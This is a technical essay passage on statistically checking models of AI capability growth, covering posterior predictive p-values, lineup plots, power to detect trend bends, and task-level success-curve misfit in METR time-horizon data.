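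In both settings, the estimate of growth assumes that each task's difficulty stays fixed. If developers start training AIs on material that resembles certain tasks, those tasks become easier relative to the others, and the model's estimates of general ability will include some of that change. A suitable test quantity is the change in each task's success rate from the earlier AIs to the later ones. In replicates with fixed difficulties, the success rates on all tasks rise together. A group of tasks whose success rates rise much faster than those of any group in the replicates would be suspicious, although it could also mean that developers have made real progress on one kind of work.

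The last four quantities in the table can be computed from the trajectory alone. They are easy to compute for the simulated series of 14 AIs in the previous section. That series came from a steady line with independent scatter, so it should look ordinary.

- The largest jump is from the sixth AI to the seventh, 1.34 doublings, or a factor of 2.5.
- Four AIs score below their predecessors. Under the line that generated the series, any given step is a fall with probability 0.27, so the 13 steps should contain 3.5 falls on average.
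- The correlation of neighbouring residuals is −0.19.
- The slope is 0.254 doublings a month in the first half and 0.159 in the second, so the doubling time lengthens from 3.9 to 6.3 months. This looks like a marked slowdown, but about 1 series in 10 from the same line would slow by at least as much.

Fitting a line to 14 evenly spaced points makes neighbouring residuals slightly negatively correlated, with an average correlation of −0.14 even when the deviations are independent. The observed correlation is therefore not evidence that AIs above the line tend to be followed by AIs below it. An analyst who refits the line to every replicate accounts for this effect even without knowing about it, but comparing the real value with zero ignores it.

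The number of falls is informative only if the series includes every AI, because a chart of the frontier leaves out AIs that don't set a record. In a complete series, too few falls would suggest that the deviations persist, for example because a company's next AI inherits the strengths of its last one.

The difference between the halves splits the series at its midpoint, which doesn't depend on what the data look like. But people usually test for a bend because they have seen one, say in early 2024. Comparing the slopes before and after that date in every series then makes the real bend look more unusual than it is, because the date marks the most striking break in the real series but not in the replicates. The remedy is to find the largest change of slope in each series, wherever it occurs, and compare those.

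### Plotting data and replicates together

A plot can show misfit that nobody thought to check for. Analysts commonly draw the replicates in separate panels next to the real data, or overlay them all in one panel, often as a band that contains, say, 95% of the simulated values at each date.

Bands are compact, but they don't show how values at successive dates are related. For example, in a trajectory of 14 AIs, the first four and last four could lie 0.3 doublings below the fitted line and the middle six 0.4 above it. Every point would be well within a 95% band, which extends about 0.75 doublings to either side. But the series would have a clear hump, and the correlation between neighbouring residuals would be 0.65, whereas independent deviations would average −0.14. If each replicate is drawn in its own panel or as its own thin line, a viewer can see that the replicates go up and down much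 more often than this series.

A plot of zeros and ones shows hardly anything, so successes and failures need more preparation. A calibration plot groups the results by the model's predicted probability and compares the prediction with the actual success rate in each group. Säilynoja and colleagues warn that the choice of groups can drastically change the plot. They recommend forming the groups with the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm instead, which puts the results in order of predicted probability and merges neighbours wherever the success rate falls as the prediction rises. For example, success rates of 10%, 50%, 30% and 90% in four equally large groups become 10%, 40%, 40% and 90%. Applying the same procedure to replicates shows how much the resulting rates would differ from the predictions if the model were right.

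In the cockroach data, this plot showed differences between the models that the bar chart could not. The one-parameter model made the same prediction for every apartment. A better model was underconfident about the apartments without cockroaches. The plot for a third model, which treated zero counts separately, stayed within the range of its replicates.

For a single AI in METR's data, the predicted probability of success depends only on how long the task takes a human, so the algorithm draws a success curve that assumes only that longer tasks are never easier. Plotting this curve over the fitted one makes a flat stretch visible without having to choose bands. But if the AI really did better on one-hour tasks than on ten-minute tasks, the algorithm would hide that misfit by merging them into a flat step.

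A model can also look well calibrated overall when its predictions are too high for some tasks and too low for others. Säilynoja and colleagues therefore also plot residuals against individual predictors. In their example, the simpler model overestimated the chance of finding cockroaches in apartments that had very few at the start of the study. For benchmark data, the obvious predictors to plot against are human time, task family, the AI's release date, and whether METR measured the human time or an expert estimated it.

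### Hiding the real plot in a lineup

People see patterns in random plots, and an analyst who knows which panel is real will find something special about it. *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics* (Buja, Cook and colleagues, 2009) proposes a remedy named after the police lineup. The analyst plots 19 replicates, puts the real plot at a random position among them, and asks someone who has never seen the real plot to pick the panel that differs most from the others. If the model is right, the real data are one more draw from it, and the viewer picks them with probability 1/20. A correct choice corresponds to a p-value of 0.05.

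The viewer doesn't need to know in advance what to look for. This avoids the problem of testing a bend only after noticing it, because any feature that stands out in the real panel had the same chance to appear in the other 19. Viewers can also explain why they chose a panel, which *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015) counts as an advantage over ordinary tests. A reason such as "the last few points are all high" shows the analyst which part of the model to work on.

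Several viewers give stronger evidence. If five people guess independently, the chance that at least three of them pick the real plot is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\left(\frac{1}{20}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{19}{20}\right)^{5-k}\approx 0.0012.$$

But when viewers see the same 20 panels, their choices aren't independent. Suppose the model is right and one panel happens to contain an outlier so conspicuous that everybody chooses it. That panel has a 1/20 chance of being the real one, in which case all five viewers are correct. If they guessed independently, this would happen once in 3.2 million lineups.

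Real lineups lie between these extremes. VanderPlas, Röttger and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical significance calculations for scenarios in visual inference*, use a parameter $\alpha$ to describe how unequally the panels attract attention. SISBID's *Advanced plots and inference* (2025), a set of teaching slides, suggests a value of about 0.15 when one or two of the simulated panels are interesting enough to get some of the picks. With that value, the probability that at least three of five viewers pick the real plot by chance is about 0.025, roughly twenty times the figure for independent viewers. Giving each viewer a fresh set of 19 replicates reduces the dependence, but all viewers still see the same real plot.

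*Validation of Visual Statistical Inference, Applied to Linear Models* (Majumder, Hofmann and Cook, 2013) reports an experiment comparing how well people viewing lineups and conventional tests detect a bad model. According to *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2023), the viewers had similar power to a t-test in simple settings and did much better than the test when contaminated data violated its assumptions.

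Li and colleagues then ran a larger experiment on residual plots, with 443 people and 7,974 evaluations. When the model had missed a curve, conventional tests rejected it in 69% of the lineups and viewers rejected it in 32%. When it had missed a change in the amount of scatter, the tests rejected it in 76% and viewers in 56%. Li and colleagues conclude that the tests are too sensitive and often reject models for faults that would hardly affect later results. That conclusion is reasonable for many uses, but the faults were real, since the experimenters had put them there. A curve too slight to see in a residual plot might still matter to someone extrapolating the trend for five years.

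The viewers' one clear advantage was that they had no setting to choose. A standard test for curvature lost much of its power on a pattern with many turns because its usual setting covers only simpler shapes.

Small data sets seriously limit what a lineup can show. Buja and colleagues made two lineups from the daily stock returns of the bank HSBC, each with seven reshuffled series beside the real one. In the series for 1998–2005, with 2,087 trading days, two bursts of volatility should reveal the real panel. They expected readers to have difficulty with the 259 days of 2005, a calm year. The plots in Li and colleagues' experiment had between 50 and 300 points, and a trajectory of 14 AIs has far fewer. The model may therefore have the wrong trend even if nobody can find the real panel.

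### Viewers who know the chart

The protocol requires that viewers have never seen the real plot, but METR's chart of time horizons is famous among the people most likely to volunteer. They may recognise the gap after a particular AI or the steep run at the end, and then pick the real panel even if the model were perfect. The analyst who fitted the trend has usually seen the plot too. Buja and colleagues allow analysts to test themselves only once, before they have seen the real plot, because afterwards they are likely to remember its quirks.

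Recruiting viewers through a crowdsourcing service, as Li and colleagues did, largely solves this. Viewers need no knowledge of AI to say which of 20 scatterplots looks different. Practice on panels that are all simulated can help them, or the analyst, get used to how irregular a steady trend looks. Buja and colleagues call this training "the Rorschach", after the inkblot test.

The other remedy is to make the real plot harder to recognise. Plotting residuals from the trend removes the familiar climb, and the names of AIs, dates and axis labels can be left out. All 20 panels should have the same release dates, because otherwise the spacing of the points will identify the real one. They also need the same colours, since *Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026) points out that a special colour for the real data builds in the difference that the lineup is supposed to test. Turning all the panels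 upside down would also make a remembered shape less useful, without changing the fit.

When the panels show residuals, the analyst has to fit a new line to every replicate and plot the residuals from that line. The real residuals average exactly zero and have no slope, because the line was fitted to the real data. If the other panels show deviations from that same line, many of them will be visibly tilted or off-centre, and viewers can pick out the real panel because it is level and centred. For a straight trend with normal scatter, Li and colleagues' method also matches the amount of scatter. The analyst draws a random normal value at each release date, fits a line to these values, keeps the residuals, and rescales them so that their squares have the same sum as in the real data. All 20 panels then have the same average, slope and overall scatter, so a viewer can only choose by the pattern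 of the points.

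## Judging whether a difference is large enough to matter

A lineup has a known error rate, because a viewer picks the real panel one time in 20 if the model is right. A conventional p-value also has a known error rate at every threshold. When the model is right, it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so it falls below 0.05 in 5% of data sets and below 0.25 in 25%. Most predictive p-values instead cluster around 0.5, some much more closely than others, so a value of 0.2 can be unremarkable for one test quantity and a sign of serious misfit for another.

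### Why predictive p-values crowd towards 0.5

The simulated series of 14 AIs gives an extreme case. Suppose the test quantity is the overall slope of the fitted line, which is 0.204 doublings a month with a standard error of 0.018. With flat priors, which treat all starting levels and slopes alike, the posterior distribution of the true slope has its centre at 0.204 and a standard deviation of 0.018. Each replicate's slope then differs from the true slope drawn for it by a further random amount of the same size. The replicated slopes therefore follow

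$$b^{\text{rep}} \mid y \sim N\big(0.204,\; 2\times 0.018^2\big).$$

Half of the simulated slopes exceed the real slope, so the predictive p-value is 0.5. It would be 0.5 for any other series, including one that rises for a year and then stays flat. Critics call this the double use of the data, because the analyst fits the line to the series and then tests it on the same series. Here both steps use the same number, the slope.

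Most test quantities overlap only partly with the fitted parameters. If the analyst knew the true parameters and simulated from those, the p-value, $U$, would be uniform when the model is right. The analyst doesn't know them, so the predictive p-value is the average of $U$ over the posterior. Averages vary less than the values that go into them, so the predictive p-value stays closer to 0.5 than $U$ does.

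Meng proved in 1994 that the chance of a predictive p-value at or below $\alpha$ is at most $2\alpha$, if the parameters come from the prior and the data from the model. To see why, suppose such a value occurs in a share $q$ of data sets. In those data sets $U$ averages at most $\alpha$. But $U$ is uniform, so its average over a share $q$ of cases is at least $q/2$, the average of its lowest values, which run from 0 to $q$. So $q/2\le\alpha$, which means $q\le 2\alpha$.

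*Posterior predictive p-values and the convex order* shows that some p-values reach this limit. An analyst who wants to guarantee at most 5% false alarms therefore has to double the p-value before comparing it with 0.05. Doubling seems perverse because these p-values usually produce too few false alarms, and in most applications missed misfits are the bigger worry. There is no corresponding limit on how tightly the p-values can cluster around 0.5.

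### The objection that the scale is unknown

*P Values for Composite Null Models* (Bayarri and Berger, 2000) gives an example in which the model assumes a normal distribution with mean 0 and unknown spread, and the test quantity is the distance of the sample average from 0. Suppose there are only four observations, all close together and very far from 0. They plainly contradict the model. But because the mean is fixed at 0, the model can fit them only with a very large spread, so the replicates also have averages far from 0. The predictive p-value never drops below 0.12, however far the observed average is from 0.

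With plug-in replicates the floor is lower, at 0.046, but still too high. This goes against the usual Bayesian intuition that drawing parameters from the posterior is safer than fixing them at an estimate. It happens because fitting moves the model towards the real data, so the real data lie closer to the fitted model than fresh data would. The replicates should therefore be less spread out than plug-in replicates are, but including uncertainty about the parameters spreads them out more. Bayarri and Berger conclude that plug-in p-values seem preferable to posterior predictive ones, although they recommend a third kind over both.

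Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura (2000), in *Asymptotic Distribution of P Values in Composite Null Models*, found the same ordering in large samples. They compare a predictive p-value of 0.25 to a temperature of 30 degrees reported without a scale, which would be hot in Celsius but below freezing in Fahrenheit. In their regression example, the model contains one predictor, and the test quantity measures how closely the data follow another. Interpreting the p-value requires knowing the correlation $\rho$ between the two predictors.

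Something similar could easily happen with AI trends. An analyst might fit horizons to release date and then use their slope against training compute as the test quantity, although compute tends to grow with release date. If compute and release date were uncorrelated, a predictive p-value of 0.25 would match the conventional p-value. Under the formula that Robins and colleagues derive, the same predictive p-value corresponds to a conventional p-value of about 0.02 at a correlation of 0.9. At a correlation of 0.99, it corresponds to a deviation of 6.7 standard errors, which a correct model would produce about once in 100 billion data sets. The check also loses nearly all its power as the correlation approaches 1, when a threshold of 0.05 detects a real misfit less than 5% of the time.

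The dispute extends to textbook examples such as Simon Newcomb's 66 measurements of the speed of light. Gelman and his co-authors tested the middle of the distribution for asymmetry and got a p-value of 0.26 from 200 replicates (with a standard deviation of about 0.03 from simulation error). They concluded that sampling variation could easily explain the asymmetry. Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk (2005), in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*, used a million replicates and got 0.208. They object that nobody can tell whether 0.208 is surprising without knowing how often a correct model produces values that low.

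Covington and Miller (2025) call posterior predictive checks the most commonly used technique for criticising Bayesian models, but note that the p-values from these checks are well known to be invalid in this sense.

### Gelman's reply

Gelman (2013), in *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values whose distributions are far from uniform*, defends the raw p-value with an example that looks at first like a case against it. There is one observation $y$ and one parameter:

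$$y \sim N(\theta, 1), \qquad \theta \sim N(0, 100^2).$$

Under the prior, $y$ has a standard deviation of almost exactly 100. A value of $y=500$ is 5 standard deviations above the mean, and the chance of a value at least that high is about $3\times10^{-7}$.

The posterior for $\theta$ has mean 499.95 and standard deviation 1. A replicate adds another unit of noise, so its standard deviation is about 1.41. With $y$ itself as the test quantity, the predictive p-value is

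$$\Pr(y^{\text{rep}}>500\mid y=500)=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{500-499.95}{1.41}\right)\approx 0.486,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. To push the p-value down to 0.025, $y$ would have to exceed about 28,000.

Gelman thinks 0.486 is the right answer. The data contradict the prior, but the prior was only meant to be vague, and it has almost no influence on the estimate of $\theta$. Widening its standard deviation from 50 to 5,000 leaves the posterior practically unchanged but raises the probability, under the prior, of a value of at least 500 from about $10^{-23}$ to 0.46. Because that probability depends so heavily on an arbitrary choice, it isn't useful for judging whether the fitted model predicts well.

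Hjort and colleagues regard that dependence as correct, because they want to test the prior and the model together. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the prior is part of what is being tested. In a model of AI trends, nobody believes the flat prior on the starting level, so evidence against it would be of no interest. The distribution of difficulty across task families is formally a prior too, but it determines how hard the model expects the next family of tasks is likely to be. If that distribution is wrong, predictions about new tasks will suffer, so a p-value that stays near 0.5 anyway is a real defect.

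In Gelman's other example, the raw p-value is unlikely to reveal a poor fit. An analyst wants to test 1,000 observations, modeled as normal, for skewness, but 990 of them are missing. The analyst fills in the missing values with draws from the fitted model, then compares the skewness of the completed data with that of fully simulated data. Because 99% of the completed data come from the model, the check will almost never detect a problem, even if the 10 actual observations are badly skewed.

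The Epoch Capabilities Index's table of scores is mostly empty. Filling the empty cells from the fitted model would make any summary of the whole table look better than it should. When checking the index, it is safer to compute the test quantity only from the cells that hold real scores, and from the same cells in the replicates.

### A bend in the trend of 14 AIs

For the overall slope, a result of 0.5 is correct but not very useful. It is more useful to know whether growth was steady. The slope of the later half minus the slope of the earlier half tests this directly. The fitted line can't absorb this difference, because adding any straight line to the series changes both slopes by the same amount.

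Bayarri and Berger prove that, with flat priors and a known amount of scatter, the predictive p-value of such a quantity is exactly uniform. Using the data twice does no harm here because the fit and the test use separate features of it.

The size of a chance difference follows from the design. Each half has seven AIs, and the squared distances of their release dates from the average date of that half add up to 95.4 square months. With a scatter of 0.5 doublings, the standard error of the difference is

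$$0.5\sqrt{\frac{1}{95.4}+\frac{1}{95.4}}\approx 0.072 \text{ doublings a month}.$$

The slowdown in the simulated series is 1.3 standard errors, and a steady trend would produce a slowdown at least that large 9.5% of the time.

In practice the analyst has to estimate the scatter, which brings back a mild form of the problem with the four observations. A real bend makes the points lie further from the single fitted line, so the estimated scatter grows and the replicates have larger bends too. With a conventional vague prior on the scatter, a two-sided threshold of 5% flags only about 2% of steady series of this length. With plug-in replicates, which fix the scatter at its usual estimate, the same threshold flags about 4%, so the plug-in method is again closer to the intended 5% here.

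#### How large a bend the check can find

A check with the right rate of false alarms may still miss most real changes. Suppose the trend doubles every 4.3 months in the first half, a slope of 0.233 doublings per month. If the standard error of the difference in slopes is 0.072, a two-sided test at the 5% level flags a difference of more than $1.96\times0.072=0.141$. The true slope in the second half must be about 0.374, a doubling time of 2.7 months, for the test to flag the series half the time. For 80% power, the true difference must be 2.8 standard errors, which means a doubling time of 2.3 months.

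Slowdowns look even worse when one expresses them as doubling times. The same calculation gives the following requirements for the second half of the series:

| Series | Speed-up, 50% power | Speed-up, 80% power | Slowdown, 50% power | Slowdown, 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 AIs over 24 months | 2.7 months | 2.3 months | 11 months | 34 months |
| 28 AIs over 24 months | 3.0 months | 2.6 months | 7.7 months | 12 months |
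| 28 AIs over 50 months | 3.5 months | 3.3 months | 5.5 months | 6.2 months |

With 14 AIs, the test could reliably detect a slowdown only if growth almost stopped. Doubling the number of AIs within the same two years helps a little. Following the trend for twice as long helps far more, because the slope of each half is then estimated over a longer period. These figures assume that the analyst knows the scatter, so the real requirements are somewhat stricter.

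A drop in the doubling time from 4.3 to 3.5 months would matter a great deal to a forecast. If both rates continued for three years, the faster one would lead to a horizon nearly four times as long. Yet the test on 14 AIs would detect the change only 11% of the time.

A check on single runs can flag a difference that is too small to matter. Suppose 3,000 runs fall in some band of human time and the model treats them as independent, each with a 50% chance of success. The success rate then has a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points across replicates, so a success rate of 52% in the real data is more than two standard deviations away. But on a success curve with a slope of 0.86, a difference of two percentage points near the middle corresponds to a change of about 10% in the time horizon, which is roughly a quarter of the ordinary scatter of the 14 AIs around their trend.

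The p-value measures how surprising the difference is under the model, and it depends heavily on the amount of data. It therefore makes sense to report the difference in its own units, with the range of the replicates, and to work out how it would change the horizon or the doubling time.

### Repairs and what they cost

#### Calibrating the p-value

Hjort and colleagues propose to find the missing scale by simulation. The analyst draws parameters from the prior, simulates a data set, and treats it as if it were real: fits the model to it, generates replicates, and computes a predictive p-value. Repeating this many times shows which p-values a correct model produces. The calibrated p-value is the share of them that are no larger than the one from the real data, and it is uniform by construction. (This treats low values as the surprising ones. If high values also count, the calibration has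 to cover both ends.)

This method requires a second layer of simulation. With 1,000 outer data sets and 1,000 replicates for each, the analyst needs a million replicates and 1,000 extra fits, which usually take more computing time than the replicates. If one fit takes ten minutes, the extra fits take about a week on a single machine. The method also needs a prior that can be sampled from, which rules out flat priors over an unlimited range.

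Robins and colleagues describe a version called the double parametric bootstrap, which simulates the outer data sets from the fitted parameters instead and so avoids the dependence on the prior to which Gelman objects. They also suggest subtracting from the test quantity the value that the fitted model predicts for it. In the example with training compute, the analyst would subtract the slope against compute that the fitted trend implies, then refit the trend to each replicate and do the same. The p-value is then approximately uniform in large samples. This method still requires a new fit for every replicate, but it takes less computation because it doesn't nest one simulation inside another.

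Calibration can't add information that the test quantity lacks, so choosing a better quantity is often the easier fix. Moran, Blei and Ranganath show this limit in *Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* by fitting a normal model to data from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme outliers. When the test quantity is the sample mean, the raw p-value settles at 0.5 whether the data are normal or Cauchy. Calibration spreads the p-values evenly between 0 and 1 in both cases, so the check still can't tell them apart. The paper acknowledges that using the largest observation as the test quantity would have exposed the misfit without calibration.

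#### Removing the test quantity from the fit

Bayarri and Berger's preferred solution, the partial posterior p-value, removes the overlap before the comparison. If $t$ is the observed value of the test quantity, they replace the ordinary posterior by

$$p(\theta \mid y \setminus t) \propto \frac{p(y\mid\theta)}{p(t\mid\theta)}\,p(\theta).$$

Dividing by $p(t\mid\theta)$ takes out what $t$ by itself reveals about the parameters. The analyst then simulates from this distribution as usual.

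For the bend in the 14-AI series, the result is the same as that of a classical t-test that estimates the scatter after allowing each half its own slope. The probability of a slowdown as large as the one in the simulated series is then 5.5%, compared with 6.7% for the ordinary posterior predictive check. Both are below the 9.5% for known scatter because this series was smoother than average. For the overall slope, the division removes all the information the data contain about the slope. With a flat prior, nothing is left to simulate from, so the check gives no probability, which is less misleading than giving 0.5.

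Partial posterior p-values can be much closer to uniform than ordinary posterior predictive ones in models with groups, such as task families. *Bayesian Checking of the Second Levels of Hierarchical Models* (2008) reports simulations in which the partial posterior p-values were nearly uniform with 5 groups, while the ordinary ones were far from uniform even with 200. There is therefore little reason to expect ordinary p-values to be close to uniform with METR's 79 families.

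$p(t\mid\theta)$ is difficult to calculate. It has a simple formula for a difference of slopes but not for the average odds ratio within task families, so for the odds ratio the analyst has to estimate it with more simulation. Each new test quantity also needs its own partial posterior, whereas one set of ordinary replicates works for all of them.

#### Holding data out

The third approach fits the model to one part of the data and compares the replicates with the rest. Moran and colleagues prove that the resulting p-value is uniform in large samples for a broad class of test quantities, if the two parts are independent. This approach can also detect overfitting. They fitted a regression with 100 coefficients to 50 observations. When they made the prior too vague, the coefficients followed the noise, and the held-out check rejected the model, but the ordinary check and two calibrated versions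 of it did not.

A model that gives every AI its own ability and every task its own difficulty also has many parameters, so this risk is relevant here. The analyst has to decide which data to hold out. Holding out new runs of the same AI on the same task tests very little of the model. Holding out single tasks leaves other tasks from the same family in the fitted data, and the shared family effect makes the held-out and fitted data dependent. Holding out whole families is better if the model is meant to apply to new kinds of task. Holding out the latest AIs tests a forecast, which raises other problems.

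Splitting the data also reduces power, which is already limited in a short series. If the analyst holds out every second AI in the 14-AI series, the standard error of the difference in slopes rises from 0.072 to about 0.113. For 80% power, the second half of the series would then have to double every 1.8 months instead of every 2.3. The split would have almost no benefit here, because the difference in slopes barely overlaps with the fit. A different random split would also give a different p-value, and some quantities, such as the largest jump between consecutive releases, lose their meaning when half the series is missing.

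Statisticians disagree on whether splitting the data is necessary in principle. According to *Rejoinder* (2000), a reply to comments on the partial posterior proposal, Michael Evans held that only separate subsets avoid using the data twice, while Hal Stern took the opposite position. In practice, it seems clearer that checks on AI trajectories should use a quantity that the model doesn't automatically match after fitting, where one exists, and reserve held-out data for large tables of runs or scores.

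### Trying many test quantities

Even with all of these repairs, a correct model is likely to fail some check if the analyst keeps adding more. The previous section lists eight test quantities. If their p-values were exact and independent, and the analyst flagged any outside the central 95%, a correct model would fail at least one check about a third of the time. Crowding of the p-values towards 0.5 lowers that figure by an unknown amount, as does any overlap between the quantities.

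The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of quantities, which gives 0.6% for each of eight. It is safe if the individual p-values are exact, but it reduces the power of a check that is already weak. For the check to have 80% power on the 14-AI series, the doubling time in the second half would then have to be 2.0 months.

A better correction is to rank the real data and every replicate on all eight quantities, find each data set's most extreme rank, and compare the real data's with the replicates'. If 30% of the replicates reach a rank at least as extreme on any of the quantities, the striking result is unremarkable. Unlike the simple division, this method accounts for the overlap between quantities, and it needs almost no extra computing. It doesn't remove the crowding, so the analyst still has to refit the model to each replicate when a quantity depends on the fit.

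The correction only works if the list is complete. An analyst who tried twenty quantities but reports only the two that failed has in effect run a different check from the one described. The same is true if the analyst chose a quantity after looking at the chart, such as a bend at a date picked by eye. The cleanest solution is to write the list before seeing the data. An analyst who has already seen the chart can still treat a difference noticed afterward as a hint about what to change in the model, and wait for data from other AIs or tasks before calling it a misfit.

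## Checking the model of tasks and runs

METR's success curve fails most clearly on the first quantity in that list, the share of AI–task pairs whose runs all succeed or all fail. Nguyen and Fithian calculated this share for METR's 228 tasks and 26 AIs, using a version of the curve with the same slope for every AI. If the fitted probabilities were right and runs were independent given how long the task takes humans, the share should be about 60%, but in the real data it is 83%.

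They fixed the probabilities at their fitted values instead of drawing them from a posterior, but that hardly matters with a gap of 23 percentage points. If every AI attempted every task, there would be 5,928 pairs, and the share would vary by less than one percentage point between replicates. Uncertainty about the curves would add little to this variation, because there are about 1,800 runs per AI.

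### Why repeated runs agree

Eight independent runs with a 50% chance of success all agree with probability $2\times 0.5^8$, or 0.8%. But 50% may be only an average over pairs that have different success rates. The probability of agreement is then the average of $p^8+(1-p)^8$ over those rates. If the rates follow a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, this is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p^8+(1-p)^8\big]=2\prod_{k=0}^{7}\frac{0.5+k}{1+k}\approx 0.39.$$

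This distribution is U-shaped, with 41% of the rates below 10% or above 90%. A single run still succeeds half the time, so the overall success rate is the same as with independent runs, and detecting the difference requires repeated runs of the same task.

Nguyen and Fithian include this kind of variation in their fuller model, through a parameter $\rho$ for the correlation between two runs of the same AI on the same task. With this correlation, $n$ runs on one task contain as much information about the average success rate as $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent runs. Beta(0.5, 0.5) corresponds to $\rho=0.5$, so eight runs on one task are equivalent to only 1.8 independent runs, while two runs on each of four unrelated tasks are equivalent to 5.3.

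The gap between 60% and 83% could have several causes. Tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty, so that an AI with an average success rate of 50% nearly always completes some of them and nearly always fails others. Or particular AIs may be better suited to particular tasks. A curve with the wrong shape would also contribute, because its probabilities would be too close to 50% for some lengths.

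The analyst has to compare AIs to separate the first two explanations. For example, ten AIs of equal ability might each attempt one task eight times. If the task is easy for its length, nearly all 80 runs succeed, whereas if the outcome depends on the match between AI and task, some AIs succeed every time and others fail every time. Each AI's runs agree in both cases, but the total number of successes is very different.

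*Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (2024) uses totals of this kind for data with the same structure, in which people label items. Its posterior predictive checks compare the number of positive votes per rater and per item. The equivalents for benchmark data are successes per AI and successes per task. METR's fit already fixes the number of successes per AI, but the only task-specific information in its curve is the task's length. If some tasks have far more successes than any task of similar length has in the replicates, tasks of the same length must differ in difficulty.

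Once the model includes a difficulty for each task, the analyst can recheck the share of pairs that agree. If replicates with independent runs now reach 83%, difficulty was enough to explain the gap. If they reach only 72%, say, something else must explain the remaining 11 points, most likely how well particular AIs suit particular tasks. Nguyen and Fithian allow for both difficulty and this match, because they think an AI's ability and a task's difficulty don't fully describe how the two interact.

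One such match appears in a March 2026 note for METR, in which the statistician Alexander Barry examined METR's modelling choices. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then had the longest time horizon of any AI METR had tested, at about 12 hours. Leaving out the 34 publicly available tasks cuts this to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most other AIs, the time horizon changes by within 5–10%.

Nearly all of the drop comes from the research problems that take about eight hours each. On four of them, success rates rose from 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% for the previous version, Opus 4.5, to 100%, 100%, 86% and 100% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. In these four problems the AI has to optimise something, and Barry notes that Opus 4.6 seems especially good at such work in general. A statistical model with one ability per AI can represent this only as a rise in ability on every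 task.

The same question arises for whole benchmarks. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a Bayesian replacement for the least-squares version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is meant to give better-justified uncertainty estimates and allow direct comparisons between AIs. A Bayesian model needs an explicit probability for each score, so an analyst can simulate tables of scores from the posterior and check whether the residuals of AIs from the same company are more alike in the real table than in the simulated ones.

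### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian relax this assumption with the model

$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)}=\alpha_j-\beta f(\log_2 t),$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the ability of AI $j$, and $f$ is a spline, a smooth curve that can bend wherever the data require it. It is the same for all AIs, and it can never fall, so longer tasks can't become easier. The fitted $f$ is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes.

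A flat stretch makes the time horizon very sensitive to small changes. Suppose an AI's success rate falls only slightly, from 52% on two-minute tasks to 48% on half-hour tasks, passing 50% at about 8 minutes. A slightly better AI, with a success rate two percentage points higher at every length, would have a horizon of 30 minutes, almost four times as long. On METR's curve, the same two points would lengthen the horizon by only about 10%. According to Nguyen and Fithian, going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both steps look the same on METR's chart.

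Their fuller model, which also lets difficulty vary between tasks of the same length, uses the same kind of spline. To find out whether the extra flexibility helps, they divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four of the groups and predicted the results in the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been the one left out. They judged the predictions by four scores:

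- The log score penalises confident mistakes heavily.
- The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome.
- A score for the 50% horizon counts failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and successes on longer ones.
- A score for the 80% horizon does the same, but a failure on a shorter task costs four times as much as a success on a longer one.

They calculated each score three times, weighting every task equally, weighting every family equally, and using METR's compromise between the two. Both of their models beat the single-slope curve on all 12 resulting scores, and the single-slope curve had beaten METR's original on 11. For most individual AIs the difference can't be distinguished from zero, so the evidence comes mainly from pooling the AIs.

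All 12 scores depend only on the success curve. A model could score best on all of them and still generate runs that disagree far too often, because none of the scores compares two runs of the same pair. Nguyen and Fithian also define a score that covers the correlations, the full log-likelihood, but it isn't among the 12. Held-out scores of this kind rank the curves, so an analyst still needs replicates to check whether the best curve can generate the data.

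The new estimates differ most from METR's for six AIs of the GPT-4 era, whose METR horizons are between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of their new horizons lie outside METR's 95% intervals. This is because these AIs cross 50% on or near the flat stretch. For the strongest AIs, the fitted curves are nearly the same.

The flat stretch has little effect on the trend in ability. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities $\alpha_j$ from their fuller model to match METR's horizons as closely as possible, and the two agreed almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.996. Their own horizons agree less well with METR's. They suggest that METR's method may inadvertently be estimating ability, because each AI's fitted curve depends on its results on all tasks, and the flat stretch covers only some of those tasks. If so, METR's points could be a good record of how fast AIs have improved, even though the minutes on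 the vertical axis are wrong for some points.

Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why longer tasks should follow the same nearly straight relationship. If tasks between two days and two weeks long turn out to be about equally hard for AIs, a small improvement in ability could raise the horizon from two days to two weeks.

### Failures on very short tasks

The shape of the curve at short task lengths matters for the strongest AIs. The logistic curve approaches 100% very quickly as tasks get shorter, but even strong AIs occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them. In a maximum likelihood fit, a failure to which the curve gave a probability of 0.1% lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, as much as ten results with a probability of one half. Such failures therefore make the fitted slope shallower, which also changes the predictions for long tasks.

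Barry tested the effect by changing every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though better results should lengthen it. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to a little over 2 hours.

These figures imply that the slope rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9. On a one-minute task, the shallower curve gives Opus 4.6 a 2% chance of failure and the steeper one 0.3%. On a one-hour task, they predict success rates of about 81% and 88%. For long tasks, the shallower curve predicts the higher success rate, and there is little data to constrain it because none of METR's tasks takes longer than 30 hours. The change mattered much less for the 50% horizons of the other AIs, which lie further inside the range of task lengths.

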